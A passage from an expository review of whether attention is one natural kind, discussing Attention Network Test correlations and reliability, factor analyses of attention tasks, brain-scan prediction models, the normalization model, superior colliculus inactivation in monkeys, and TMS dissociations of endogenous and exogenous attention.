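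Later work with adults found that the attentional networks interact. MacLeod, Lawrence and colleagues (2010), in *Appraising the ANT*, pooled 15 studies with 1,129 healthy people and found that the cue affected how much conflict impaired performance in every study. They concluded that the networks, as the test measures them, are not independent. *Testing the behavioral interaction and integration of attentional networks* (2009) reports that people overcome conflict more easily after a cue to the right place and less easily after a cue to the wrong one.

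However, abilities can interact in a task and still be uncorrelated across people. In a cycling club, strong riders may be no more likely than weak ones to have heavy bicycles, yet on a steep hill a heavy bicycle slows a weak rider more than a strong one. The interaction shows that alerting affects how people resolve conflict, but not that people who benefit most from a warning are better or worse at ignoring misleading arrows.

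*Psychometric Considerations of the Attention Network Test* (MacLeod, 2009), the master's thesis behind the 2010 paper, reports how the test's alerting, orienting and executive scores correlated in the pooled sample. When MacLeod scored the test by response times, alerting and orienting correlated at only 0.06, and he found no evidence that either correlated with executive attention. The correlations with executive attention were larger when he scored the test by errors, at −0.33 for alerting and 0.20 for orienting.

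The error scores may mislead, though, because all three come from the same set of trials and people make most of their mistakes on the incongruent ones. A few mistakes when incongruent arrows follow a double cue will both worsen a person's executive score and lower their alerting score. MacLeod asked whether the links between scores were a matter of "measurement or of mind", and thought the mind was at least part of the answer.

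### Why a real correlation can disappear

A test is reliable to the extent that it gives people the same scores when they take it again. Researchers can estimate reliability by randomly splitting each person's trials into two halves, scoring each half and correlating the two scores across people. MacLeod and colleagues did this for the response-time scores and found correlations of 0.20 for alerting, 0.32 for orienting and 0.65 for executive attention. The full test has twice as many trials as each half, so they also estimated its reliability, at 0.38, 0.55 and 0.81 respectively.

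Low reliability weakens correlations, because a score that is mostly noise can't agree with anything, including another measurement of itself. The usual formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.5, and the tests of them have reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. Researchers should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.17, which is 0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.4). If they didn't correct for the tests' unreliability, they would conclude that one ability accounts for 3 per cent of the variation in the other, when it actually accounts for 25 per cent. A study of 40 people would usually fail to detect this correlation.

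Difference scores are especially prone to this. People who are fast with congruent arrows are usually fast with incongruent ones too. Subtracting one time from the other removes this stable difference between people, but the random variation in both times remains. If the two times vary equally across people, the reliability of the difference is:

(reliability of each time − correlation between the times) ÷ (1 − correlation between the times)

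If two average times each have an excellent reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.85, the difference between them has a reliability of 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.33. Fan and colleagues found the same kind of drop. People's overall response times correlated at 0.87 between the two sessions, and every difference score correlated less strongly.

Craig Hedge, Georgina Powell and Petroc Sumner described the underlying problem in 2018 as a reliability paradox. Experimenters prefer effects that nearly everyone shows to about the same degree, because those effects replicate consistently. But correlations depend on differences between people, and these effects vary little from person to person. In MacLeod's pooled data, executive scores had about twice the variance between people that orienting scores had, while the random variation within each person was similar for both. This largely explains why the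 executive score is more reliable.

MacLeod warned that, with such unreliable scores, a missing correlation is not evidence that the abilities are unrelated. This is true of small studies, but it is too cautious for his own, which had 1,129 people. With reliabilities of 0.38 and 0.55, a perfect correlation between alerting and orienting would appear as about 0.46. He observed 0.06, which corresponds to a true correlation of roughly 0.13, and even the top of his margin of error corresponds to only about 0.24. A true correlation of 0.5 between orienting and executive attention would appear as about 0.33, which a sample that large would be very likely to detect. So the three response-time scores can't plausibly reflect a strong common ability, though they could reflect a weak one.

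Unreliable scores also cast doubt on many claims that an illness damages one kind of attention and spares the others. MacLeod reviewed 39 articles that compared groups, compared testing sessions or related the scores to some other measure. He found significant results for executive attention in 31 of them, for alerting in 15 and for orienting in 12. Illness and training may affect executive attention most, but it is also the ability that the test measures best. In schizophrenia, several studies found a problem only with executive attention, another only with alerting, and another with both orienting and executive attention. He found only mixed support for the idea that the quality of the scores explains this pattern. More testing would help to settle such disagreements, because the reliability of the scores rises to a respectable level as people complete more sessions, according to *Repeated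 measurement of the components of attention using two versions* (2010).

### Looking for a common factor

With a larger set of tests, researchers can use factor analysis. They calculate the correlation between every pair of tests and look for a few hidden variables, or factors, that would produce those correlations. A test's loading on a factor is the strength of the link between them.

*Measuring the Interrelations among Multiple Paradigms of Visual Attention* (Huang, Mo and Li, 2012) applied this kind of analysis to tasks that vision scientists use to study attention. The subjects were 257 students in Guangzhou, who did 17 tasks, according to *How do we measure attention?* (Treviño, Zhu and colleagues, 2021). All nine of the main tasks loaded strongly on one factor, which Huang and colleagues called *a*, by analogy with *g*, the factor for general intelligence. It accounted for 35 per cent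 of the variation in scores, and the individual tasks accounted for the rest. If every pair of tasks were equally correlated, each correlation would be about 0.3. None of the tasks required people to concentrate for a long time, so *a* is at most a general factor of selective attention.

Skogsberg's group at Northwestern University found less unity. According to Treviño and colleagues, the group gave 222 students 11 tasks and sorted the tasks into four clusters, one of them for sustained attention. The two studies had only one task in common, tracking several moving objects. The groupings a factor analysis can find depend on which tests it includes, so the two results may not conflict.

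Treviño and colleagues ran their own study online with 636 people aged 18 to 81. Each person did 14 tests, six from experimental psychology and eight that clinicians use. The researchers expected five of the experimental tests, all of selective attention, to load on one factor. They worked out a structure from 357 of the people and checked it on the other 279. The structure they settled on had five factors:

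- Attentional capacity, which covered tracking moving discs, remembering shapes, comparing the numbers of blue and yellow dots, and two clinical tests.
- Search, which covered finding a T among Ls and three clinical tests, such as joining numbered circles in order.
- Digit span, or how many digits a person can repeat forwards or backwards.
- Arithmetic, measured by word problems.
- Sustained attention, measured by a task in which people press a button for each street scene in a long series and hold back for the occasional mountain.

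The test with misleading arrows, which is closely related to the executive score in the Attention Network Test, loaded on none of the five factors. The factors correlated with one another at between 0.25 and 0.61. A model with a general factor above the five fitted the data about as well as a model without one. Treviño and colleagues assume that this general factor is something like general intelligence, not Huang and colleagues' *a*.

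Their caution makes sense given the results when they put all 14 tests on a single factor. The arithmetic problems loaded on it at 0.59, but the search for a T loaded at only 0.24, and the arrows at −0.09, close to zero. It would be odd to call a factor "attention" if it is more closely related to arithmetic than to visual search, a standard laboratory test of attention.

The two tests with weak loadings also share a scoring method, which compares an easier condition with a harder one. The search score is the extra time each additional letter adds, and the arrow score is the gap between congruent and incongruent trials. The other 12 tests, with loadings between 0.34 and 0.72, kept more of whatever makes a person good at tests in general. By Treviño and colleagues' figures, the search and arrow scores had reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.85, so noise is not an obvious explanation for the weak loadings.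 The loadings fit better with the idea that comparing conditions removed most of what the other tests share.

### Predicting scores from brain scans

In *A brain-based universal measure of attention*, Yoo, Rosenberg and colleagues (2021) looked for a common ability in the brain by scanning 94 young adults during three tasks: the one with street scenes and mountains, one that required tracking moving objects, and a test of short-term memory for visual displays. Scores on the three pairs of tasks correlated at 0.37, 0.46 and 0.48. These correlations are much higher than those in the Attention Network Test, and none of the three scores is a difference between response times. The correction for unreliability would raise the correlations to between 0.54 and 0.76, though these figures are probably too high if the scores averaged more than one session.

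The researchers then built models that predict a person's score from a brain scan:

1. They measured how closely the activity in each pair of brain regions rose and fell together, and treated this as the strength of a connection.
2. They picked out the connections whose strength correlated with people's scores on one task.
3. They used these connections to fit a formula that predicts the score.
4. They tested the formula on a person whose data had played no part in building it, and repeated this for everyone.

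Yoo and colleagues found that a model built from one task also predicted scores on the other two, even after they dropped every connection that correlated with performance on the other tasks. The most useful connections involved frontal and parietal areas, regions below the cortex, and the salience network, which responds to important events. Yet the models predicted nearly as well when the researchers left out any one of ten networks. The researchers also built a general measure that needs only a scan of a person at rest. The published version of the study, *A brain-based general measure of attention* (2022), reports that this measure predicted attention scores in four independent datasets totaling 495 people.

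Taken at face value, these predictions suggest that findings about attention do carry over from one task to another. According to *Differences in the functional brain architecture of sustained attention and working memory*, connections that researchers picked out from just 25 adults doing the task with street scenes also predicted performance in other samples on the Attention Network Test and on the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink while ignoring the word it spells.

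In the one dataset where Yoo and colleagues used the Attention Network Test, they predicted how much each person's response times varied from trial to trial, not the difference scores for alerting, orienting and executive attention. This variability is a sensible sign of lapses in concentration, so one would expect a measure of sustained attention to predict it. The result leaves open whether the three difference scores have anything in common.

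A brain model can also predict an attention score without identifying the mechanism behind it. *Functional brain networks predicting sustained attention are not specific to perceptual modality* (2025) compared models built from visual tasks with models built from listening tasks. Each kind predicted sustained attention in the other sense, although they relied on largely different connections. This is good evidence that people who concentrate well on sights also concentrate well on sounds, which supports treating sustained attention as one category across the senses. It is much weaker evidence that the connections in either kind of model produce this ability.

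### Speed, effort and intelligence

A common factor may reflect something that affects performance on almost any test. Someone who slept badly or is bored in the scanner will probably do worse on all three of Yoo and colleagues' tasks. People who are generally fast will do well wherever speed counts. Even in the Attention Network Test, where subtracting response times should remove the effect of general speed, people with slower overall response times had larger executive scores (a correlation of 0.44). Age could also produce a common factor in a sample aged 18 to 81, since many abilities decline together as people get older.

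Yoo and colleagues checked for some of these causes. In a dataset of 113 children and adolescents, some of whom had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the predictions from brain scans still correlated with symptom ratings at 0.22 after the researchers controlled for age and IQ. Higher predicted scores went with less hyperactivity, which suggested that the model wasn't just measuring arousal. The measure therefore seems to capture something besides intelligence, but it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in symptom ratings. People who moved their heads more in the scanner also did worse at tracking objects, and controlling for movement reduced the accuracy of the predictions more for that task than for the others.

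A stronger check is whether attention tests correlate more closely with one another than with tests that nobody regards as tests of attention. Treviño and colleagues came closest to making this comparison by including arithmetic, and the attention tests did not form a single group separate from arithmetic.

### What correlations can't settle

Two attention tests can use the same mechanism even if people's scores on them don't correlate. If the mechanism worked equally well in all healthy adults, scores would differ only because of other things, such as eyesight or practice, and might not correlate at all. The low correlations in the Attention Network Test fit Taylor's view that executive attention is a separate concept, but they don't rule out a shared mechanism of this kind.

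One mechanism can also have parts that vary separately. A camera's aperture and shutter speed, for example, are independent settings, but both affect how much light reaches the film.

A high correlation between attention tests does not show that they depend on the same process. People with a strong grip tend to have a large lung capacity, because both go with body size and fitness. A doctor could use grip strength to make a rough guess about someone's lungs, but studying the muscles of the hand would not explain how oxygen enters the blood. Similarly, a general measure of attention could be useful for finding children who need help at school, even if the tests behind it depended on quite different processes.

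If being a natural kind is a matter of degree, as Griffiths holds, that usefulness still counts toward being one. In Yoo and colleagues' study, performance on one task predicts performance on another fairly well, while the three scores in the Attention Network Test hardly predict one another. But comparing people who already differ can only help predict who will do well. To learn whether a treatment that improves one ability will improve another, researchers have to change one ability and see what happens to the rest.

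## What brain recordings and interventions show

Neuroscientists can record from neurons while an animal attends, or silence part of the brain and see which abilities are impaired. The recordings are the best evidence that many cases of attention have something in common in the brain, because one equation accounts for a wide range of them.

### One equation for many effects

A neuron in the visual cortex responds to things in a small part of the visual field, called its receptive field. It responds more to some things, its preferred stimuli, than to others. For example, it may respond more to dots moving up than to dots moving down. When a monkey attends to something in a neuron's receptive field, the neuron often fires more than when the monkey attends elsewhere, even though the image on the screen and the monkey's eye position are the same.

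Experimenters reported this effect in several forms that seemed to conflict:

- In some experiments, attention multiplied a neuron's response by about the same factor for every stimulus.
- In others, it had the same effect as raising the stimulus's contrast, so it made a large difference to faint stimuli and little difference to strong ones.
- In others, it made neurons respond to a narrower range of orientations or directions.
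- When two stimuli shared a receptive field, attending to the one the neuron did not prefer lowered its response.

Researchers had proposed different theories to explain these results. Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, showed that a single equation produces all of them:

response = (attention gain × stimulus drive) ÷ (suppressive drive + constant)

The stimulus drive is how strongly the stimulus would excite the neuron if nothing else affected it. The attention gain is 1 for most neurons and more than 1 for neurons that respond to the attended place or feature. Reynolds and Heeger call the pattern of gains across neurons the attention field. The suppressive drive is an average of gain × stimulus drive over a large pool of neurons, including many that prefer other places and features. Dividing by the pool's activity is called normalization. The constant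 determines the contrast at which a neuron reaches half its maximum response. Attention acts before the division, so it affects both the numerator and the denominator.

In an example with invented numbers, some dots move up and others down within one receptive field. Each set of dots gives a drive of 10 to the neurons that prefer its direction and 0 to the others. Half the pool prefers upward motion and half downward. The constant is 5, and attending to one direction gives the neurons that prefer it a gain of 2. Multiplying the result by 60 gives the firing rate, in spikes per second, of a neuron that prefers upward motion.

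| Dots in the receptive field | Monkey attends to | Gain × drive | Suppressive drive + constant | Spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up only | somewhere else | 10 | 5 + 5 | 60 |
| Up and down | somewhere else | 10 | 10 + 5 | 40 |
| Up and down | the upward dots | 20 | 15 + 5 | 60 |
| Up and down | the downward dots | 10 | 15 + 5 | 30 |

Attending to the downward dots increases the drive to the neurons that prefer downward motion, which raises the suppression for the whole pool. The neuron's response therefore falls from 40 to 30, although attention never reduces any neuron's gain. This is how the model implements biased competition.

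The equation also explains why attention sometimes acts like extra contrast and sometimes doesn't. Suppose the stimulus is small and the monkey's attention spreads widely around it. The gain, written g, then multiplies the drive of the whole pool, and the response at contrast c is:

maximum × gc ÷ (gc + constant) = maximum × c ÷ (c + constant ÷ g)

A gain of 2 therefore halves the contrast that the neuron needs to produce a given response. With an invented constant of 20, attention raises the response from 33 to 50 per cent of the maximum at 10 per cent contrast, but only from 80 to 89 per cent at 80 per cent contrast, because the neuron is already close to its limit.

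Now suppose the stimulus is large and the monkey attends only to its centre. The surrounding part of the stimulus still suppresses the neuron but gets no gain, so the response is:

maximum × gc ÷ (gc + bc + constant)

Here b is the strength of suppression from the surround. If b is 0.5, a gain of 2 raises the highest response the neuron can approach from 67 to 80 per cent of the maximum, so attention increases the response even to very strong stimuli.

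Reynolds and Heeger use their model to reconcile two experiments on V4 in macaques. In 2000, Reynolds, Pasternak and Desimone averaged the responses of 39 neurons and found large effects of attention at intermediate contrasts but only modest ones at high contrast. In 2006, Williford and Maunsell used a similar task and found that attention raised responses by about 80 per cent at low contrast and about 20 per cent at high contrast. The stimuli were small compared with the receptive fields in the earlier experiment but filled them in the later one. The monkeys in the later experiment also had to make an accurate eye movement to the target, which may have narrowed their attention. The model produces results similar to both when the sizes of the stimulus and the attention field are changed to match these differences.

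This is weaker than predicting the results in advance. Reynolds and Heeger adjusted some of the numbers by hand, didn't try to fit the data precisely, and had to guess how widely the monkeys spread their attention. A theorist who can choose the attention field after seeing the results has the same freedom as one who chooses the weights in a priority map. But the model also predicts that changing the size of the stimulus and of the attended area should change one form of the effect into the other. Katrin Herrmann and colleagues tested this with people in 2010 and found the predicted change. *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1* describes the model as notably successful in explaining how attention interacts with contrast.

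*A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses* (Lee and Maunsell, 2009) presents a similar model, in which attention works only through the normalization that adjusts neurons' responses when several stimuli are present. The model accounted well for recordings in which the effects of attention and normalization were measured separately in the same neurons. If it is right, attention in the visual cortex does not need a separate mechanism. Reynolds and Heeger suggest that attention may have evolved by reusing existing normalization circuits.

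### Is attention amplification?

In *Attention Is Amplification, Not Selection* (2021), the philosophers Peter Fazekas and Bence Nanay argue from models like this that the brain carries out computations such as normalization whether or not anyone is attending, and that attention is the amplification of some of the inputs to these computations. On this view, selection is a common result of attention rather than attention itself. In the example with the dots, attention only doubles one of the inputs, and normalization produces the rest of the effect. Like Prinz, Fazekas and Nanay look for attention's single nature in the brain, but recordings support amplification much better than gamma synchrony as an explanation of what attention is.

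One objection is that normalization occurs throughout the brain. Louie and Glimcher (2019) report that researchers have found it in many brain regions and several senses, and that it helps explain how the brain combines the senses and makes decisions. *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1* adds that it explains neural responses in animals from different phyla. Normalization therefore can't distinguish attention from everything else. This doesn't refute Fazekas and Nanay, who identify attention with amplification and treat normalization as something that happens anyway.

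Amplification is also widespread, however. A brighter light increases the input to the same computations, but nobody calls that attention. Fazekas and Nanay can exclude this case by requiring that the amplification come from within the brain. Running is harder to exclude. When a mouse runs, neurons in its primary visual cortex respond much more strongly to what it sees, and it detects things better, according to Xia, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Common and distinct neural mechanisms of attention*. Stimulating a brain region that controls running has the same effect on the neurons, even when the stimulation is too weak to make the mouse move. Xia and colleagues think it may be reasonable to call this a form of visual attention. Anyone who disagrees needs to add a condition about what the amplification is for, such as helping the animal respond to a target, which would make Fazekas and Nanay's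 theory more like Wu's.

The equation also doesn't specify where the gain comes from. *Deconstructing Interocular Suppression* models how the images in the two eyes suppress each other. It multiplies the input by two gains of separate strengths, one for attention that a stimulus attracts and one for attention that follows a goal. So the two kinds of attention could affect visual neurons in the same way even if entirely different circuits controlled them. In that case, findings about the effects of one kind would apply to the other, but findings about its control would not.

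It is also unclear how far the equation extends beyond the senses. *Are neuronal mechanisms of attention universal*, a review of sensory and motor maps in the human brain, describes the attention field as a pattern of gain across a map. In Reynolds and Heeger's model, the map's dimensions are position and orientation. It is much harder to identify the dimensions of a map for trains of thought, or for the conflict between wanting to shout and deciding to keep quiet. Alertness is easier to fit in, since it could be a uniform gain across the map.

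### Silencing part of the midbrain

Recordings can show that neurons fire more when a monkey attends, but not whether the extra firing helps the monkey do the task. To find out, experimenters have to interfere with the brain. One method is to inject muscimol, a drug that silences nearby neurons for a few hours.

Zénon and Krauzlis (2012), in *Attention deficits without cortical neuronal deficits*, temporarily silenced part of the superior colliculus, the midbrain structure that corresponds to the fish tectum in Hommel and colleagues' account. Their monkeys watched patches of moving dots without looking directly at them and had to detect a change in the direction of motion. After the silencing, the monkeys were much worse at detecting changes on the affected side. Yet recordings from MT and MST, two motion-sensitive areas of the visual cortex, showed that neurons still fired more for attended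 dots, by as much as before.

This result shows that the extra firing in MT and MST is not enough for a monkey to do well. The firing may still be necessary, because a later stage that depends on it could fail while the firing continues. The result also doesn't show that there are two kinds of attention, since the cortex and the colliculus might be two stages of one process.

Silencing the colliculus could impair vision or movement rather than attention. Katz, Bohlen and colleagues (2025) addressed this possibility in monkeys with optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically altered neurons. They produced brief deficits in covert attention that were limited to particular places and independent of sensory and motor functions.

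Like the colliculus, the frontal eye field, an area at the front of the cortex that helps control gaze, contributes to attention. Bollimunta, Bogadhi and Krauzlis (2018), in *Comparing frontal eye field and superior colliculus contributions to covert spatial attention*, silenced each area in monkeys. Because the two areas differ in size and shape, the same dose of a drug could affect one more strongly than the other, so the researchers used changes in the monkeys' eye movements as a common measure of each intervention's strength. Silencing either area could impair attention, but silencing the colliculus did so when the changes in eye movements were only half as large.

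### Attention as an effect

Krauzlis and three colleagues had already offered an explanation in *Attention as an effect not a cause* (2014). They propose that attention is a by-product of how animals make decisions, and reject the idea that it exists to manage limited resources in the sensory cortex. To choose well, an animal has to estimate its current situation, and in doing so it gives some sensory signals more weight than others. Signals with little weight barely affect what the animal does, so it appears to be filtering them out. They think the main circuits responsible are older than the cortex and centre on the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help animals choose actions by their value.

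*Attention-related modulation of caudate neurons depends on superior colliculus activity* reports that, in two macaques, the effect of attention on neurons in the caudate, part of the basal ganglia, depended on signals from the colliculus. The study suggests that silencing the colliculus impairs attention by changing how the basal ganglia process the relevance of a stimulus.

This supports the proposed circuit more than it supports the slogan that attention is an effect, not a cause. The uneven weighting of signals could result from the process of decision-making and still cause a monkey to miss a change in the dots. Krauzlis and colleagues make a good case against a separate attention system that filters signals before any decision begins. Their case leaves open whether the weighting itself should be called "attention", a point on which Mole and Henry disagree with Anderson.

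Later experiments also make the 2012 result look like weaker evidence of a gap between attention and cortical activity. Bogadhi and Katz recorded from a small region on the floor of the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the temporal lobe. Silencing the colliculus reduced the effect of attention on neurons there and made them less selective for particular objects. Katz and Krauzlis (2025), in *Effects of inactivating primate superior colliculus on frontal eye field neurons*, trained two macaques on a task with two kinds of block. In one, the monkeys were rewarded for releasing a joystick when moving dots changed direction. In the other, they had to ignore the dots and respond when the central point changed brightness. Neurons in the frontal eye field fired more for the dots when the monkeys had to monitor them. Silencing the colliculus reduced both this difference and the number of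 changes the monkeys detected.

Folkert, Katz and Krauzlis (2026), in *Attention-related LFP power in macaque FEF and fSTS*, used similar blocks to study local field potentials, which reflect the combined electrical activity of many cells near an electrode. Silencing the colliculus reduced the effect of attention on this activity by about half in the frontal eye field. In the temporal region it had relatively little effect, though it strongly affected the firing of neurons there. The researchers infer that the colliculus contributes to different mechanisms in the two regions. The findings are preliminary because they come from a conference abstract about two monkeys.

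Zénon and Krauzlis's title is therefore accurate for MT and MST but not for the cortex as a whole. According to Krauzlis (2025), *Interactions between cortical and subcortical circuits for visual attention*, the circuits through the midbrain act on processing stages after the early visual cortex. This makes it more likely that the 2012 experiment disrupted a late stage of selection while an earlier stage continued to work.

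Fazekas and Nanay could respond that the amplification that matters for attention occurs in the frontal eye field or the temporal region. This may be true, but they would need a way to identify the relevant amplification in advance. If they counted only the amplification that disappears when performance drops, no such experiment could count against their view.

### Seeing better and answering more readily

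A monkey may detect more changes after a cue because it has become better at telling changes from non-changes, or just because it has become more willing to report a change. Psychologists call the first an increase in sensitivity and the second a shift in criterion. They distinguish the two by also counting false alarms, which are reports of a change when there was none.

In an invented example, a monkey without a cue detects 69 per cent of changes and gives false alarms on 31 per cent of the trials with no change. After a cue, it detects 84 per cent. If its false alarms fall to 16 per cent, it has become more sensitive. If they rise to 50 per cent, it has only become readier to respond. The usual formulas are:

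sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Without the cue, the monkey's sensitivity is 1 and its criterion is 0. In the first case, the cue raises its sensitivity to 2 and leaves its criterion at 0. In the second, the cue leaves its sensitivity at 1 but lowers its criterion to −0.5, so the monkey needs less evidence to report a change.

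Luo and Maunsell (2015), in *Neuronal modulations in visual cortex*, recorded from V4 in monkeys doing a task that separated changes in sensitivity from changes in criterion. Several of the usual effects of attention on V4 neurons appeared when the monkeys' sensitivity changed but not when their criterion did. Luo and Maunsell concluded that attention is "not a unitary process in the brain" but consists of distinct mechanisms, with signals in different regions.

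Other experimenters have separated criterion from sensitivity in people. In *Reward expectation yields distinct effects on sensory processing and decision making*, the reward for correctly answering "yes" on one side of the display differed from the reward for correctly answering "no". Switching which answer earned the larger reward shifted people's criterion by 0.46 on that side and by 0.07 on the other, where the rewards didn't change. Their sensitivity changed by 0.15 and 0.05 respectively, and the analysis favoured there being no difference between the sides.

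Luo and Maunsell point out that the cueing task, a common method for studying attention, doesn't separate its two components. People might respond faster to a target at a cued place because they see it better, because they need less evidence before pressing the button there, or both. A faster reaction time alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Whether the result shows that attention is more than one kind of thing depends on whether a shift in criterion counts as attention. A monist could say that it doesn't, and that Luo and Maunsell have shown how to separate attention from a bias in favour of one answer. Wu's definition makes this reply harder to defend, because being readier to respond to one place than another looks like selecting that place to guide behaviour.

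Other evidence makes the division between brain regions less clear. According to *Single trial neuronal activity dynamics of attentional intensity*, neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the frontal lobe, respond strongly to changes in either sensitivity or criterion, so at least one region is involved in both. Silencing the superior colliculus also removed the improvement in sensitivity that monkeys normally get from a cue, which is unexpected if the visual cortex alone is responsible for sensitivity.

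Another experiment on V4 gave a conflicting result. Its task separated the place a monkey was attending to from the place it was about to look at. Sensitivity improved where the eyes were about to land, while bias increased at the attended place, and V4 activity there varied with bias and not with sensitivity. The two experiments used different tasks, and it isn't yet clear which difference between them explains the conflict. Until it is, it would be risky to treat V4 as the part of the brain responsible for sensitivity.

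Researchers have also divided attention into more components. Ghosh and Maunsell (2022), in *Neuronal correlates of selective attention and effort in visual area V4*, distinguished how strongly a monkey favours one place over another from how much effort it puts into both. They controlled the two independently by changing the task difficulty or reward size at each place. They argue that tasks can engage the two to different degrees. Experiments that compare an attended place with an ignored one usually change both at once, because a monkey that attends more to one place may also be trying harder overall.

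### Magnetic stimulation and two ways of directing attention

Two experiments suggest that the distinction between endogenous and exogenous cues, which Anderson doubts is worth drawing, corresponds to something in the human brain. Both used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head briefly disturbs activity in the cortex below.

In *Extinguishing Exogenous Attention via Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (2020), Antonio Fernández and Marisa Carrasco showed people two striped patches, one on each side of the screen. Just before the patches appeared, a brief cue drew exogenous attention to where one of them would be. As the patches appeared, the experimenters delivered two magnetic pulses to the part of the early visual cortex, at the back of the head, that processed one of them. A signal then told people which patch's tilt to report.

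When the pulses affected the patch that people did not have to report, the cue had its usual effects at high contrast. People did better after a valid cue and worse after an invalid one than after a neutral one. When the pulses affected the patch they had to report, both effects disappeared. The early visual cortex therefore appears necessary for the effects of exogenous attention on this task.

Fernández, Nina Hanning and Carrasco then tested endogenous attention in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation to frontal but not occipital cortex disrupts endogenous attention* (2023). This time, pulses to the early visual cortex made no detectable difference to the cue's benefits and costs. In a second experiment, pulses to a region of the right frontal cortex, probably the human counterpart of the monkey's frontal eye field, weakened the cue's effect so much that neither the benefit nor the cost was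 statistically significant.

In a double dissociation, one intervention disrupts ability A but not ability B, and another disrupts B but not A. These experiments show most of this pattern, but neither tested whether stimulating the frontal region leaves exogenous attention intact.

The timing of the pulses also complicates the comparison, because they came only while the patches were on the screen. Exogenous attention acts quickly and fades, whereas people need longer to direct their attention deliberately and can then maintain it. The early visual cortex might have contributed to endogenous attention before the patches appeared, when there were no pulses to disrupt it. Still, stimulation at the same place and moment affected the two kinds of attention differently in the two experiments, which is hard to explain if they work in exactly the same way.

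### Shared parts and separate parts

In a 2024 review, Xia and colleagues compare the mechanisms of attention across types and species and conclude that some mechanisms are shared and others are distinct. They use "goal-driven" and "stimulus-driven" for roughly what other psychologists call endogenous and exogenous attention.

In one experiment on stimulus-driven attention in monkeys, researchers silenced the posterior parietal cortex while recording from the frontal eye field. Neurons there still responded normally to a single stimulus, but responded much less than before to a stimulus that stood out because it differed from those around it. When the monkeys looked freely at pictures, the conspicuous parts also had less influence on where they looked on the affected side.

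The frontal eye field is involved in both goal-driven and stimulus-driven attention. It helps direct goal-driven attention by sending signals to the visual cortex, and it receives information from the parietal cortex about what stands out. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that people have a separate network for each kind of attention. Researchers who study people usually assign goal-driven attention to an upper network, which includes the frontal eye field and part of the parietal cortex, and stimulus-driven attention to a lower one. But Xia and colleagues note that some studies of people have found parts of the upper network active in stimulus-driven attention as well.

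Comparisons between species also show both similarities and differences. In monkeys, people, mice and barn owls, brain areas that prepare eye or head movements also influence how the animal processes what it senses. In monkeys and mice, signals from the frontal cortex increase responses in the visual cortex, but through different connections. The mouse's frontal cortex mainly activates one type of inhibitory cell that suppresses another, which releases the excitatory neurons from inhibition. In monkeys, as far as researchers know, the signals mostly go directly to excitatory neurons, though there are signs of the mouse's arrangement in primates too. The frontal areas involved probably did not evolve from the same ancestral area either, so the case resembles Griffiths's example of bat and bird wings.

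Wang, Herman and Krauzlis (2022), in *Neuronal modulation in the mouse superior colliculus during covert visual selective attention*, found that a cue increased the firing of neurons in the mouse superior colliculus at the cued place without reducing it elsewhere. This would be expected if attention there works by amplification, whereas researchers have often thought that structures below the cortex suppress distractions.

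Selective attention and arousal, an animal's general level of wakefulness, have similar effects on the cortex. Even in an alert monkey, the neurons in a narrow column of cortex alternate between vigorous firing and near silence. The monkey detects a change on the screen more easily if it comes during an active period. When the monkey is more aroused, as judged from the size of its pupils, the active periods become longer. When it attends to a place, they become longer only in the columns whose receptive fields are at that place. Xia and colleagues think attention and arousal may use the same circuits on different scales.

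If alertness and selection share a mechanism, monists would find it harder to leave alertness out of attention. They could have justified excluding it with evidence that the two work differently, but the neural evidence suggests the opposite. Alerting and orienting scores in the Attention Network Test are only weakly correlated, but this doesn't contradict a shared mechanism, because differences between people could come mainly from how other processes use it. The neural evidence is indirect, though, because two processes can affect a column of neurons in the same way for different reasons, and arousal also affects memory, mood and almost everything else an animal does.

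### What a dissociation can prove

Suppose a mechanic cuts a car's handbrake cable and finds that the footbrake still works. In another car, she drains the brake fluid and finds that the footbrake fails but the handbrake works. She has shown that these cars have two braking mechanisms. She hasn't shown that the mechanisms have different functions, since both slow the car or keep it from moving. She also hasn't shown that "brake" is a useless category, although it is more useful to a driver than to someone ordering spare parts.

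Dissociations between kinds of attention have the same limits. If the frontal cortex is necessary for endogenous but not exogenous attention, the two depend on at least partly different mechanisms. That would be a problem for Prinz and for anyone who expects findings about one kind of attention to hold automatically for the other, but not for Wu or Mole.

An intervention that disrupts one task and spares another doesn't necessarily show that they depend on different mechanisms. The disrupted task may just be harder, as a weak battery may fail to start a car but still power its radio. Double dissociations, in which each task can be disrupted while the other is spared, are more convincing because difficulty can't explain both results if the same task is always the harder one. Differences between brain areas can also depend on the task. Early experimenters concluded that the superior colliculus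 and the frontal eye field were not involved in covert attention because neurons there, unlike those in the parietal cortex, didn't respond more when monkeys attended without moving their eyes. Xia and colleagues point out that the monkeys had to divide their attention between the centre of the screen and another place. When later experimenters had monkeys attend to one stimulus among several, attention strongly affected neurons' responses in all three areas.

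Taylor's question about Boyd's account of natural kinds, where one mechanism ends and another begins, also applies to attention. If different circuits control the gain in endogenous and exogenous attention but visual neurons respond to both in the same way, one scientist could describe two mechanisms with a shared final stage and another could describe a single mechanism with two controls, and neither would be wrong about the neurons.

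The predictions a description supports matter more than the choice of description. If the strength of normalization differs between two groups of neurons, researchers can reasonably expect any form of attention that works by changing their inputs to affect the two groups differently. If a drug changes the chemical signals that arousal and selective attention share, they have a reason to test its effects on both. A finding about the frontal cortex's control of endogenous attention gives them much less reason to expect the same of attention drawn by a sudden flash, and almost no basis for predicting how people resolve a conflict between responses.

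## Effects of peripheral vision that were credited to attention

Brain experiments can reveal how attention works only if their tasks measure attention. In *Visual Attention in Crisis*, Ruth Rosenholtz argues that several of the best-known tasks mostly measure how much detail people lose away from where they are looking. If she is right, psychologists have credited attention with effects of peripheral vision, and fewer effects belong in the category of attention than they thought. Thirty commentaries on her article, and her reply to them, appeared in November 2025.

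### Signs of a crisis

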